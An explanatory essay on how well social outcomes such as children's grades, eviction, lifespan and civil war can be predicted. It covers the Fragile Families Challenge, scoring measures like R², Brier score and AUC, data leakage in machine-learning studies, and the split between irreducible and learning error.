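# Limits on predicting social outcomes, and what they mean for AI in decisions and forecasts

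## What it means to predict a social outcome, and how predictions are scored

Social outcomes are things that happen to people or that people bring about together, such as a school grade, an eviction, a birth, a hit song or a war. Doctors, judges, banks, landlords and social workers have to guess at some of them, increasingly with the help of machine learning, which is software that derives a prediction rule from past cases. Researchers disagree about how well such software can predict social outcomes. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but it also arises because people use "predict" for different tasks and score those tasks in different ways.

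The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of children born around 2000 in 20 large American cities, with interviews from birth to age 9 and again at 15. In an open competition called the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used the data up to age 9, which included 12,942 variables, to predict outcomes at 15, including each child's average grade. The best model for grades reached an R² of 0.19, where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. The best algorithm was not very accurate for one girl, whom they call Bella. Her parents were married and had steady jobs, and her mother described an ordinary, friendly childhood, but at 15 Bella was fighting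 at school and struggling in class, and she eventually dropped out.

### Future events and things already present

Engineers also use the word "prediction" when software labels a photograph "cat", although the cat is already in the picture. *Limits to prediction* (Salganik and Narayanan, 2024), the introductory reading for a Princeton course, reserves the word for future events. It gives reasons why telling cats from dogs is much easier: the image contains everything needed for the right answer, no one in it is acting strategically, and the internet supplies a practically endless stream of labelled examples. Predicting a teenager's grades has none of these advantages.

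Success at recognition shows that learning methods can find very intricate patterns when those patterns are in the input. This makes it less likely that a poor algorithm is to blame when a social prediction fails. But it doesn't show that the input to a social prediction contains the answer. Bella's father died after the age-9 interviews, so no analysis of those interviews would have revealed his death.

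In medicine, the label "risk prediction" often covers both recognising a condition that already exists and forecasting a future event. The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The tumour already is or is not malignant, so this is recognition from incomplete information. A tool that estimates someone's chance of a heart attack in the next ten years forecasts an event that has not happened.

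Narayanan had drawn a similar distinction in a 2019 talk, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, with a middle category for automated judgement, such as spam filtering or essay grading, where people disagree about the right answer. He called the prediction of social outcomes "fundamentally dubious" and made the falsifiable claim that AI does not predict them substantially better than a hand-scored formula with a few variables. He has since told Fortune that this criticism largely does not extend to generative AI.

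### The parts of a prediction task

"Can we predict how children turn out?" is too vague to answer. A prediction task needs a stated outcome, the information available beforehand, a horizon (the time between the last of that information and the outcome), and a set of past cases to learn from. For the grades, the outcome is the child's self-reported marks in English, history, maths and science, averaged on a scale from 1 to 4. The information is the survey data up to age 9, the horizon is six years, and the models learned from 2,121 children. Changing any of these creates a different task, which may be much easier or harder.

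The most obvious influence on how well an outcome can be predicted is the horizon, the time between the data and the outcome. As Yan and Rahal (2024) point out in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes much of the poor accuracy in the Fragile Families Challenge to its long horizon. That is plausible, but the Challenge used a single six-year horizon, so it cannot show how fast accuracy falls with time. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, treat the rate of decline as an open question and note that models in social services often predict only weeks or months ahead.

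The wording of the outcome matters just as much. Yan and Rahal expect the amount of pure chance to differ between whether somebody will have a child and when. Broad outcomes also tend to be easier to predict than narrow ones because accidents cancel out, so good grades in most classes should be easier to predict than an A in maths. Cantrell and colleagues tested this on 484 outcomes from the same family survey. As expected, composite scales, which average several survey items, had a higher median R² than the other outcomes, but both values were tiny (0.06 against 0.02).

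Tools are sometimes described as predicting one outcome when they were trained on another. A tool sold as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime was usually trained on records of re-arrest, because those are the data available, and some of its accuracy may come from predicting where police make arrests.

A subtler change is to use information from after the event has started. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) calls this "peeking". For example, a forecaster might predict a post's final reach after watching it spread on Twitter for a while, or a film's total takings after its opening weekend. Peeking works far better than forecasting beforehand, and it can help a marketing department adjust a campaign. But it amounts to predicting that a film will succeed because it is already succeeding, which doesn't help a studio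 decide which film to make.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Someone who calls an outcome unpredictable may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

*Current models predict it badly.* A competition can establish this by scoring models on holdout data, which are cases the organisers kept back from the modellers. One competition did so for grades at age 15. The claim covers only the models built so far, so a later model that predicted well would overturn it.

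*No model could do better with this information.* If two children gave identical answers up to age 9 and then got different grades, any rule must make the same prediction for both and be wrong about at least one. Lundberg and colleagues call this irreducible error. Learning error, by contrast, comes from a model missing the best rule. A low score does not prove that no model could do better, since hundreds of teams could all have missed the same thing. Researchers can't test this directly by comparing children with identical answers, because no two children share all 12,942, so the argument has to be indirect. For example, in *Births are difficult to predict*, a study of who in the Netherlands would have a child within three years, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) simulated reproductive biology to estimate how much error chance in conception and pregnancy would cause by itself.

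Calling an outcome unpredictable can mean that no information could ever be enough to predict it, which is a claim about the world. Martin and colleagues contrast a die roll with the return of a comet. Even a perfect forecaster can give only the odds for a die. Yan and Rahal object that nobody is in a position to make such a claim about a social outcome, because an outcome is predictable or unpredictable only relative to some body of information. Researchers would find the final limit only once they had measured everything relevant without error and found the exact rule connecting it to the outcome, and nobody would know when they had done so.

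The objection seems right as a warning against confident claims that the limits are permanent. But it gives little support to optimists, because if nobody can tell how much of the remaining error is chance, nobody can promise that more data will remove it. Yan and Rahal themselves accept that chance may account for a large part of that error.

Many decisions, such as whether an agency should use a model this year, require knowing only how well that model predicts, not how well the best possible model could. That limit matters to those who fund research. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) argue in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* that if the best known score is far below the limit, better models or data may be worth paying for, but if it is close to the limit, the money might do more good in measures that work without accurate predictions.

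### R² and the Brier score

All of this presupposes a score. For an outcome measured in numbers, such as a grade, the usual one is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is what happened to person i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome among the training cases. The top of the fraction adds up the model's squared errors and the bottom adds up the squared errors from giving everyone the average. A model that does worse than the average gets a negative R², which happens quite often on holdout data.

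R² is easy to misread because it measures the reduction in squared errors, which is larger than the reduction in the typical error. The R² of 0.19 for grades means the model's squared errors were 81% of those from guessing the average. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so the typical error was only about 10% smaller than if the researchers had ignored all 12,942 variables.

For an event that either happens or does not, a good forecast is a probability. The standard score comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up what he described as a controversy of more than half a century over how to grade forecasts:

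Brier score = (1/N) Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. Now suppose a forecaster knows nothing except the base rate b, the share of people to whom the event happens, and gives everybody that number. A fraction b of the cases contribute (1 − b)² each and the rest contribute b² each, so the score is b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b², which simplifies to b(1 − b). This is what the bottom of the R² fraction becomes for a yes/no event, once divided by N. It follows that

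R² = 1 − Brier score / b(1 − b)

so R² for a yes/no event is the Brier score rescaled so that the base-rate guess gets 0 and perfection gets 1. (The match is exact if the base rate is the same in the training and holdout cases.) Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, list the same quantity under its other names, the scaled Brier score and the Brier skill score.

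The rescaling matters because raw Brier scores look good whenever the event is rare. A forecaster who predicts the base rate for every case scores 0.09 when the base rate is 10% and about 0.01 when it is 1%. A Brier score of 0.08 therefore means little without the base rate.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If a person's true chance of the event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. The second term does not depend on the forecast, and is about 0.19 for a person with a true risk of 25%.

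Because of that leftover term, even a perfect model can have a low R². *Risk prediction for individual patients* (van Dalen, 2026) simulated 100,000 people, gave each a risk, and let events happen with exactly those probabilities, so the risk score was perfect. Its R² was 8% when the risks were spread in a bell shape around the middle and 33% when they were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It reached 61% only when most people had risks near 0 or 100%. A low R² can therefore come from a bad model or from a good model of people whose risks are much alike, and R² alone isn't enough to tell which.

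R² can be low even when group differences are large. N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?* describes a gap in lifespan of roughly three years between social groups in the United States. That is a great deal of lost life, but the spread within every group is more than 25 years, so knowing a person's group barely helps predict their age at death.

### AUC and skill

AUC, the score that medical and criminal-justice studies report most often, measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who had the event than to a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

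AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing all of ADNEX's cancer probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, though every woman would then appear to be at low risk. When they checked the model on 894 patients, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than the probabilities implied. They still count AUC among the scores that every study should report. Van Dalen is more critical of AUC and would judge risk scores on calibration, which is how closely stated risks match actual rates. For example, the event should happen to about 25 in 100 of the people given a risk of 25%. Calibration isn't enough on its own either, because a model that gives everyone the base rate is well calibrated but can't separate people at higher risk from those at lower risk.

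The choice of score can determine how accurate predictions appear. Hofman and colleagues applied one simple model of how far Twitter posts would spread to one collection of posts, and varied only the design of the test, using designs that were each defensible. A researcher who measured AUC on a subset of the posts could have called the predictions extremely accurate, while another who measured R² on all of them would have reported that 60% of the variation remained unexplained.

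Skill is how much better a model predicts than a simple rule does. Weather forecasters, for example, compare their models with crude rules, such as that tomorrow will be like today. R² already measures skill in this sense, with the average as the crude rule. Because the average is a very weak baseline, Cantrell and colleagues subtracted from their models' R² the R² of a formula with a single variable, chosen automatically for each outcome. Among the tenth of outcomes that their models predicted best, the median R² was 0.35, and the median gain over the one-variable formula was 0.06.

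A model's large advantage over a baseline can shrink when the baseline improves. One set of models predicted teenagers' height with an R² of 0.62, against 0.33 for a formula that used only the child's sex. Adding one obvious variable to the formula, the child's height at age 9 relative to other children, raised its R² to 0.62 as well.

### One thousand people

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people will be evicted within a year. A model flags 60 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags 135 of the other 900, or 15%. So 135 of its 195 flags are wrong.

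To compute a Brier score, the flags must be converted to probabilities. The fairest choice is the actual rate in each group, which is 31% for people with a flag (60 out of 195) and 5% for people without one (40 out of 805). The baseline is a forecaster who gives everybody 10% and flags no one.

| Measure | The model | 10% for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of people classed correctly) | 82.5% | 90% |
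| Sensitivity (share of events caught) | 60% | 0% |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 31% | no flags |
| AUC | 0.725 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| R² | 0.12 | 0 |

The model is less accurate than a forecaster who never flags anyone. Accuracy counts a missed eviction and a needless flag as equal mistakes, and when the event is rare, the easiest way to avoid mistakes is to flag no one. Improving a model can even lower its accuracy. When Van Calster and colleagues adjusted the cancer-risk model ADNEX so that its probabilities matched the observed cancer rates, its Brier score improved but its accuracy at the usual cut-off got worse.

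Sensitivity doesn't count the 135 people wrongly flagged, and precision doesn't count the 40 whom the model missed. The AUC of 0.725, which many papers would call fair, doesn't reflect how rare the event is. R² reflects both the ordering and the probabilities, but a value of 0.12 doesn't show that flagged people face six times the risk of the rest, which a housing charity might want to know. R² also depends on the probabilities the forecaster attaches to the flags. If the forecaster predicted 1 for everyone flagged and 0 for everyone else, the Brier score would be 0.175 and R² about −0.94, even though the same people would be flagged.

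Precision is low mainly because the event is rare. Suppose it happened to 1% of people instead of 10%, and the model still correctly flagged 60% of them and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest. The AUC would still be 0.725, but precision would fall from 31% to about 4%.

Real studies show the same pattern. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The AUCs ran from 0.69 to 0.93, but only 6% to 17% of the people classed as high risk went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. Some of the original papers had reported much higher precision because about half the people in their samples were cases, a far higher share than is found in any clinic. Spittal and colleagues also calculated how often one fairly good algorithm's high-risk labels would be right in different populations.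 About 0.1% would be right for suicide in the general population, compared with 66% for repeat self-harm among people whom a hospital had just treated for self-harm.

None of these scores accounts for how harmful a mistake is. In the invented example there are 135 wrong flags for 60 right ones, a little over two to one. The usual cut-off for ADNEX allows up to nine women to have more extensive surgery than they need for each cancer it finds, because missing a cancer is much worse. By that standard two to one is a good ratio, but it is harder to justify if a flag means that a landlord turns the applicant away.

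## Measuring how predictable life outcomes are

The best eviction model in the Fragile Families Challenge reached an R² of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the invented model for 1,000 people. When a score is as low as 0.05, people can usually object that someone else could have done better, but the organisers chose a research design that makes this objection much harder to raise.

### The common task method

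A researcher who both builds and scores a model can overestimate or underestimate how predictable an outcome is. If she tries dozens of versions and reports the one that happened to suit her test cases, the score will be too high. If she is a poor modeller, a low score reflects her skill more than the outcome's predictability. In the common task method, which is routine in machine learning but still rare in social science, an organiser recruits many researchers to predict the same outcomes from the same data, using any technique they like. The organiser scores every entry by the same measure and withholds the answers for the test cases.

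Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, argue that the result is hard to dismiss whether the scores are surprisingly high or surprisingly low. Overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training cases that don't recur elsewhere, can't explain high scores, and critics can't attribute low scores to a single researcher or method.

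The argument is stronger for high scores than for low ones. A high score on hidden answers proves that the outcome can be predicted that well, at least for similar cases. If many teams all score low, they probably didn't all overlook an easy improvement, but they all used the same variables and the same few thousand cases, so a better dataset could still allow better predictions.

Long-running surveys are well suited to such a contest just after a round of interviews, when nobody outside the survey team has seen the answers. Salganik and colleagues held theirs after the age-15 interviews of the Future of Families study.

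### The Fragile Families Challenge

The organisers gave participants a file on 4,242 families. Its 12,942 variables came from vocabulary tests, height and weight measurements, interviewers' notes on the home and neighbourhood, and interviews with mothers, fathers, teachers and the children. Social scientists had designed the survey to explain how children's lives unfold, and had published more than 750 articles from it. About 73% of the cells were empty, many because a question did not apply to the family or the family had missed an interview. The organisers also removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy.

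The organisers picked six outcomes, measured when the child was 15. Two were about the child (average grade and "grit", or perseverance), two were about the household (eviction, and material hardship such as hunger or unpaid bills), and two were about the main caregiver (losing a job, and taking part in job training). Participants received the outcomes for half of the families to learn from. The organisers used another eighth for a public leaderboard and hid the remaining three-eighths until the end. Between March and August 2017, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them made with machine-learning methods that social scientists seldom use.

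*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best scores to two decimal places. The last column below converts each R² into the reduction in typical error compared with guessing the average for everyone.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² of 160 teams | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | 0.23 | 12% |
| Average grade | 0.19 | 10% |
| Grit | 0.06 | 3% |
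| Eviction | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Job training | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Caregiver's job loss | 0.03 | 1.5% |

These figures slightly overstate how well the winning entries predicted outcomes. The organisers used the same holdout data to pick the best of the 160 entries and to score it, so some of the winner's margin is luck, although Salganik and colleagues think the effect is small. The task was also easier than real forecasting, because participants learned from the age-15 outcomes of other children in the same survey round. Someone forecasting when the children were 9 would have had no age-15 outcomes from this cohort.

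The organisers compared the entries with a simple regression on four variables that an expert had chosen: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9. The best entries could draw on thousands of variables but did only somewhat better than this regression, and many entries did worse.

Salganik and colleagues also found that, for every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. This is less damning than it sounds, because low scores nearly guarantee it. Suppose two teams each reached an R² of 0.19 for grades by finding unrelated patterns. A sensible model with little information keeps its predictions near the average, so the mean squared difference between the two teams' predictions would be about 0.38 times the variance of grades,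 while each team's mean squared error would be 0.81 times that variance.

The result of combining the entries is a better clue. If two teams had found unrelated patterns, pooling their predictions could have produced an R² of 0.38. When the organisers pooled the real entries, accuracy did not improve substantially, so the teams must have found largely the same pattern despite using quite different techniques.

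Every team predicted many of the children well, but they also all made large errors on the same few. These were mostly children with unusually high or low grades. For example, Bella, whose father died, had a predicted grade average of 3.06 and an actual average of 1.50. For eviction, job loss and job training, the large errors were for families who experienced the event. A model with little useful information does best by guessing close to the average for everyone, so it makes large errors on the families a social worker would most like to find in advance.

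This result is awkward for the field that produced those 750 articles, and Salganik and colleagues offer three possible responses. Researchers may understand children's lives much less well than they thought. Prediction may be a poor measure of understanding, since a careful description of the wealth gap between Black and white Americans is knowledge even if it can't be used to predict how rich a given person will be. Or the existing understanding may be correct but lack a theory of why these outcomes should be hard to predict. The second response applies to much of the published work, but it is less useful to an agency that has to predict one person's outcome.

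### From six outcomes to 484

Because those six outcomes might have been unrepresentative, Cantrell and colleagues used the same survey and the same years of background data to predict nearly everything that could sensibly serve as an outcome at age 15. They started from 1,616 variables, added composite scales, and dropped variables that would be hard to compare, such as questions that interviewers asked only some families. That left 484 outcomes, including asthma, honours classes, and whether the inside of the home was dark.

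For each outcome, the researchers trained up to 15,160 models, combining 17 types of model with different ways of scaling the data and choosing variables, and trying many settings for each. Picking the best of thousands of models on the cases used for the final score would inflate that score, so they chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another. They also set aside half of the families for a final check after peer review. They studied five of the Challenge outcomes, and for each one the Challenge winner's score was within the margin of error of theirs, so the automated search roughly matched what dozens of competing teams had produced by hand.

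The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03, and for 31% of them the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Median skill over a one-variable formula was 0.01. The formula also beat the chosen model for 31% of outcomes, even though it had been one of the candidates. With so few families, the candidate that performs best on the selection data often isn't the best on new cases.

A minority of outcomes were far more predictable. The table shows some of them, with the score of the one-variable formula alongside.

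| Outcome at age 15 | R², chosen model | R², one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Skin colour, as the interviewer rated it | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Waist measurement | 0.40 | 0.48 |

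Most of these outcomes were already largely settled when the child was 9. A heavy nine-year-old tends to become a heavy teenager, and most adults who have ever smoked regularly by the time their child is 15 had started long before. For body mass index, income and asthma, thousands of other variables added almost nothing to the accuracy of a prediction based on a single variable. Height showed a larger gain, 0.29, but it vanished once the formula also included height at age 9.

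Outcomes about a parent alone were also more predictable than those about the teenager alone, with a median R² of 0.11 against 0.02. The gap remained when Cantrell and colleagues separated outcomes with an earlier measurement from those without one. It therefore isn't only because the survey had asked parents the same questions in earlier rounds but hadn't asked nine-year-olds about things like dating. Adults may lead more settled lives than teenagers, though the design can't rule out other explanations. The groups' R² values also overlapped a great deal, so the type of an outcome is a poor guide to how well a model will predict it.

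The study had several limitations that might mean better scores are possible. Each model learned from at most about 1,700 families, which is few by machine-learning standards. The researchers used standard software, so the results don't cover newer tools such as TabPFN, a model pretrained on a wide variety of small tables. They also didn't tailor a model to each outcome, as someone interested only in eviction would.

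The test may have been easier than real use, because the training and test families came from one cohort whose members reached 15 at about the same time. An agency has to apply a model built on past data to people in later years, and patterns change over time. Government records cover many more people but usually contain less about each of them. In the Dutch study of births, predictions from a small survey were more accurate than predictions from registers of the whole population, because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

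The median of 0.03 applies to one kind of task, predicting six years ahead from a detailed survey of a couple of thousand American families. The survey deliberately included many unmarried parents, and with them many poor families and families of colour, so its sample is closer than most to the people whom child-protection and criminal-justice models assess.

### Longevity, unemployment and the birth lottery

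Lifespan is a good test case because everyone dies and nobody can misreport their age at death. Breen and Seltzer (2026), in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, linked the 1940 United States census to death records for 121,000 men born in 1910. They tried to predict each man's age at death from his education, income, race, occupation, housing and marital status at about 30. The most educated men lived nearly three years longer on average than the least educated, but the best model had an R² of only 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82. The study tests only how well social position in early adulthood predicts lifespan, since the census data had no information on health. The death records also covered only men who died between 1975 and 2005.

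Having more information about each person improves predictions less than one might hope. In *The Limits of Predicting Individual-Level Longevity*, Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues (2026) fitted 12 models to a long-running survey of older Americans, using more than 150 predictors that included health history and habits. The machine-learning models were about as accurate as the traditional statistical ones. According to a conference abstract for the paper, the best average AUC was 0.87, a high score, but the models failed to account for most of the differences between individual lifespans.

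Both statements can be true because the survey includes people of different ages. A model can rank them well just by giving older people a higher risk, and Breen and Seltzer note that age was by far the strongest predictor. Their own study followed men born in a single year, so a model could not rank them well by age alone.

The evidence for machine learning is stronger when the outcome is employment. In *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment*, Kuikka (2026) used Finland's population registers to predict long-term employment and unemployment. Models built from decision trees, which use yes/no questions to split people into smaller and smaller groups, outperformed logistic regression, the traditional formula for yes/no outcomes. But the overall accuracy came from people who had jobs. The models were wrong about most of the unemployed, the people an employment service would want to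 find.

In *Rags or Riches*, Hastings and Parolin (2026) asked how well childhood circumstances predict adult life in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and South Korea. They found education more predictable than economic outcomes, and moves up or down the income ladder much harder to predict. Poverty was far more predictable in the United States than in the other countries. The highest R² in the study was 0.35, and many were much lower. Adding race, family wealth and a parent's imprisonment to the American models improved the predictions only slightly.

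If the same kind of data predicts poverty well in one country and badly in another, the score partly reflects how each society works. A high R² for poverty means that forecasts are more accurate, but it can also mean that children who grow up poor tend to stay poor.

Some life outcomes have been predicted with scores above 0.2. Breen and Seltzer cite an earlier study that predicted people's socioeconomic status in midlife from 4,000 variables with an R² of 0.5. That is about as high as the score for household income in the 484-outcome study and far higher than any score in the Challenge.

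### How a false success arises

Some published scores are much higher still, and readers have to decide whether the outcome is more predictable or the study contains an error. A common error is leakage, where the training or test data include information that would not be available when making a real prediction. Civil war prediction is a well-documented case.

Political scientists have long used logistic regression to study which countries fall into civil war, based on features such as national income, poverty and type of government. Several papers then reported that newer methods, such as random forests (large collections of decision trees), predicted civil war far better, in some cases almost perfectly. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) started with 124 papers and checked the code of the 12 that predicted civil war,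 tested their predictions on separate cases, and had published their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression.

In one paper, the error came from imputation, which researchers often use to fill the many gaps in country records with estimates based on the rest of the table. The researchers imputed the training and test sets together, so information could pass from one to the other. If the table also includes the outcome column, an estimated income figure for a test case can partly reflect whether war broke out there. Two other papers wrongly reused a dataset that had already been imputed. The fourth used variables that were stand-ins for the outcome.

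When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC over logistic regression shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had also inflated the scores of the simple formulas, but the complex models gained more because they are better at finding faint patterns, including false ones. Leakage can therefore make machine learning appear to have an advantage.

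The corrected results remove the evidence that complex models had done much better than logistic regression, but they leave open how predictable civil war is. Logistic regression still had some ability to rank countries by risk, and four papers are a small sample of the field.

Civil war prediction also shows that a model's score can be unreliable when the event is rare. One of the 12 papers, which had no leakage problem on Kapoor and Narayanan's list, tested its models on data with only 11 outbreaks of war. The leading model had an AUC of 0.85, with an uncertainty range of 0.66 to 0.95, and its lead over rival models could easily have been due to chance. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

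Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review in law found errors in 156 of 171 papers. These counts include only known cases, and they can't be used to estimate the rate in science as a whole because reviewers tend to look where they expect problems. They also don't show that the researchers were careless, and Narayanan has found several such failures in his own work.

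Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types and turn them into a form of 21 questions, which they call a model info sheet. For somebody judging a score, the main questions come down to these:

- Did the researchers set the test cases aside before they did anything else to the data, including filling gaps and choosing variables?
- Would every variable be known on the day of the prediction, and is any of them the outcome in disguise? One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took blood-pressure drugs.
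- Do the test cases come later in time than the training cases, and do they involve different people? Several medical studies put images from the same patient on both sides.
- Do the test cases look like the ones that will matter in practice? A study of autism diagnosis left out the borderline cases, which are the hardest.
- Did the simple baseline go through the same procedure, and is the gap between the two models larger than the margin of error?

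Careful reading of a paper is not enough to answer these questions. Finding the errors in the four civil-war papers required the code, because none was visible in the text. A completed info sheet would have exposed each error, provided the researchers filled it in truthfully and outsiders could check it against the code.

The common task method gives firmer protection against leakage, because participants don't have the answers to the test cases. But its results can still mislead if the organiser chooses cases that differ from those on which the model will later be used. Leakage has inflated the reported accuracy of models even in the prediction of child maltreatment. A working tool, unlike a scientific claim, can also go through a small live trial before full use. The leaked information isn't available yet in a live trial, so a score inflated by leakage falls to the model's real accuracy.

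## Finding out where the remaining error comes from

A researcher who has ruled out leakage and still has a low score knows how wrong the predictions are, but not why. For grades in the Fragile Families Challenge, the best model left 81% of the squared error. Some of that error may remain because the survey lacks the relevant facts, and some because the modellers failed to learn what the survey does contain. A better algorithm could remove only the second kind. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) separates the two kinds and examines the causes of each. It is the published version of the interview study that included Bella.

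### Splitting the squared error

For people who would answer every question in the survey identically, the single prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average outcome. Call a person's outcome Y, the answers X, the true average for people with those answers m(X), and the model's prediction f(X). Then the error for one person is

Y − f(X) = [Y − m(X)] + [m(X) − f(X)]

Squaring this gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The product averages out to zero. Within a group of identical-looking people, m(X) − f(X) is the same for everyone, while the distances Y − m(X) above and below the group's own average cancel. (This holds for people from whom the model did not learn.) What remains is

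E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

where E means the average over the population. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among people who look the same in the data. The other is learning error, the distance between the model's prediction and the best possible one.

In an invented example, four children have identical answers and grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Their true average is 3.0, but the model predicts 2.6 for each of them. The irreducible error is the average squared difference between their grades and 3.0, which is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1) / 4 = 0.625. The learning error is (3.0 − 2.6)² = 0.16. The two add up to 0.785, which equals the average of the model's four squared errors.

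Now suppose the survey gains a question about whether a relative nearby helps with school. The two children with low grades answer no and the other two answer yes. The answers split the children into two groups with average grades of 2.25 and 3.75, and the irreducible error falls to 0.0625. If nobody retrains the model, it still predicts 2.6 for all four children and its total error is still 0.785, so the learning error rises to 0.7225. A better model could now remove most of the error.

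The choices that define the task and the choices that modellers make affect the two parts differently:

| Change | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a different outcome | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| Ask each person more questions | Falls or stays the same | May rise |
| Learn from more people | No change | Falls |
| Use a different method | No change | Can rise or fall |

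People who propose "more data" to fix poor predictions may therefore mean adding people to the dataset or asking each person more questions. Adding people can't reduce irreducible error. Asking more questions can, but the model then has more to learn from the same number of cases, so the total error may go up.

A score measures the total error, but not how much of it is learning error and how much is irreducible. Since learning error can't be negative, irreducible error can't be larger than the total, which for grades is about 81% of the variance. The score doesn't set a minimum for irreducible error, and anyone who claims that grades are unpredictable would need one.

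### Forty families

Lundberg and colleagues could not calculate the split for grades, so they interviewed families to look for causes of the error. They chose from the 1,591 families whose outcomes the organisers had withheld from the modellers, and limited the sample to children born in three cities who had reported their grades at 15.

In each city, Lundberg and colleagues divided the children into thirds by the grades that the Challenge's most accurate model had predicted. From each third they took the child who had most exceeded the prediction, the child who had fallen furthest below it, and one child at random from each of three bands in between. This gave 45 families, 18 of them chosen because the prediction was so far off. Seven families refused or could not be reached or scheduled, and the researchers replaced two of them, which left 40. The families lost were slightly more often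 those of children who had done worse than predicted.

A team of 16 researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people, of whom 39 were the young adults and 34 were their main caregivers. The researchers worked in pairs. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades or the size of the prediction error, because an interviewer who knows that a child did badly may steer the conversation towards a disaster that explains it. The second interviewer knew both and could add questions at the end.

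This precaution doesn't cover the families, who knew how things had turned out and may have remembered events in a way that fit the outcome. And a sample of 40 families that deliberately over-represents the extremes can show what kinds of things cause prediction errors, but not how much of the total error each kind causes.

Some of the remaining error comes from events after the last interview used for prediction, at age 9. When Bella's father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella, left more or less without a parent, began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and mostly did well, working in the dining room where his parents could see him. But in the one term for which the survey recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games there. The model had predicted a GPA of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother then stopped him working in the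 basement, and by his account he got As in all his other years.

Some of the error can come from influences the survey didn't ask about. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that qualified her for a better school, and later rebuilt their basement so that she and her mother could move in. Lola's grade average was 3.75, while the prediction was 3.04. A survey could have asked about relatives and neighbours who helped her, but the interviews didn't reveal a short list of missing questions that would have helped predict outcomes for most children.

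Prediction error can come from survey questions that are too coarse. At age 9, Hennessey answered that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights, and times when her mother threw her out or called the police. The data did not distinguish her from a child who was merely distant from her mother. The model predicted 2.71 and her average was 1.25. Some of this may have happened after she was 9, in which case a finer scale would have caught only part of it.

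Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the average outcome for people with the same survey answers. It does not depend on any one person's outcome, so a life story cannot illustrate it. The stories are also weaker evidence of irreducible error, because they cannot show how much of a miss is learning error. Nobody knows the true average for children with Hennessey's answers. If it was 2.0, poor learning caused 0.71 points of the model's 1.46-point miss, and only the rest came from what the survey did not record.

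The argument that learning error is large relies on counting instead. If all 12,942 variables were yes/no questions, there would be 2^12,942 possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert could cut the list to 1,000 variables and rule out everything except their separate and pairwise effects, there would still be 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 children. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone knows enough about children's lives to cut the list much further.

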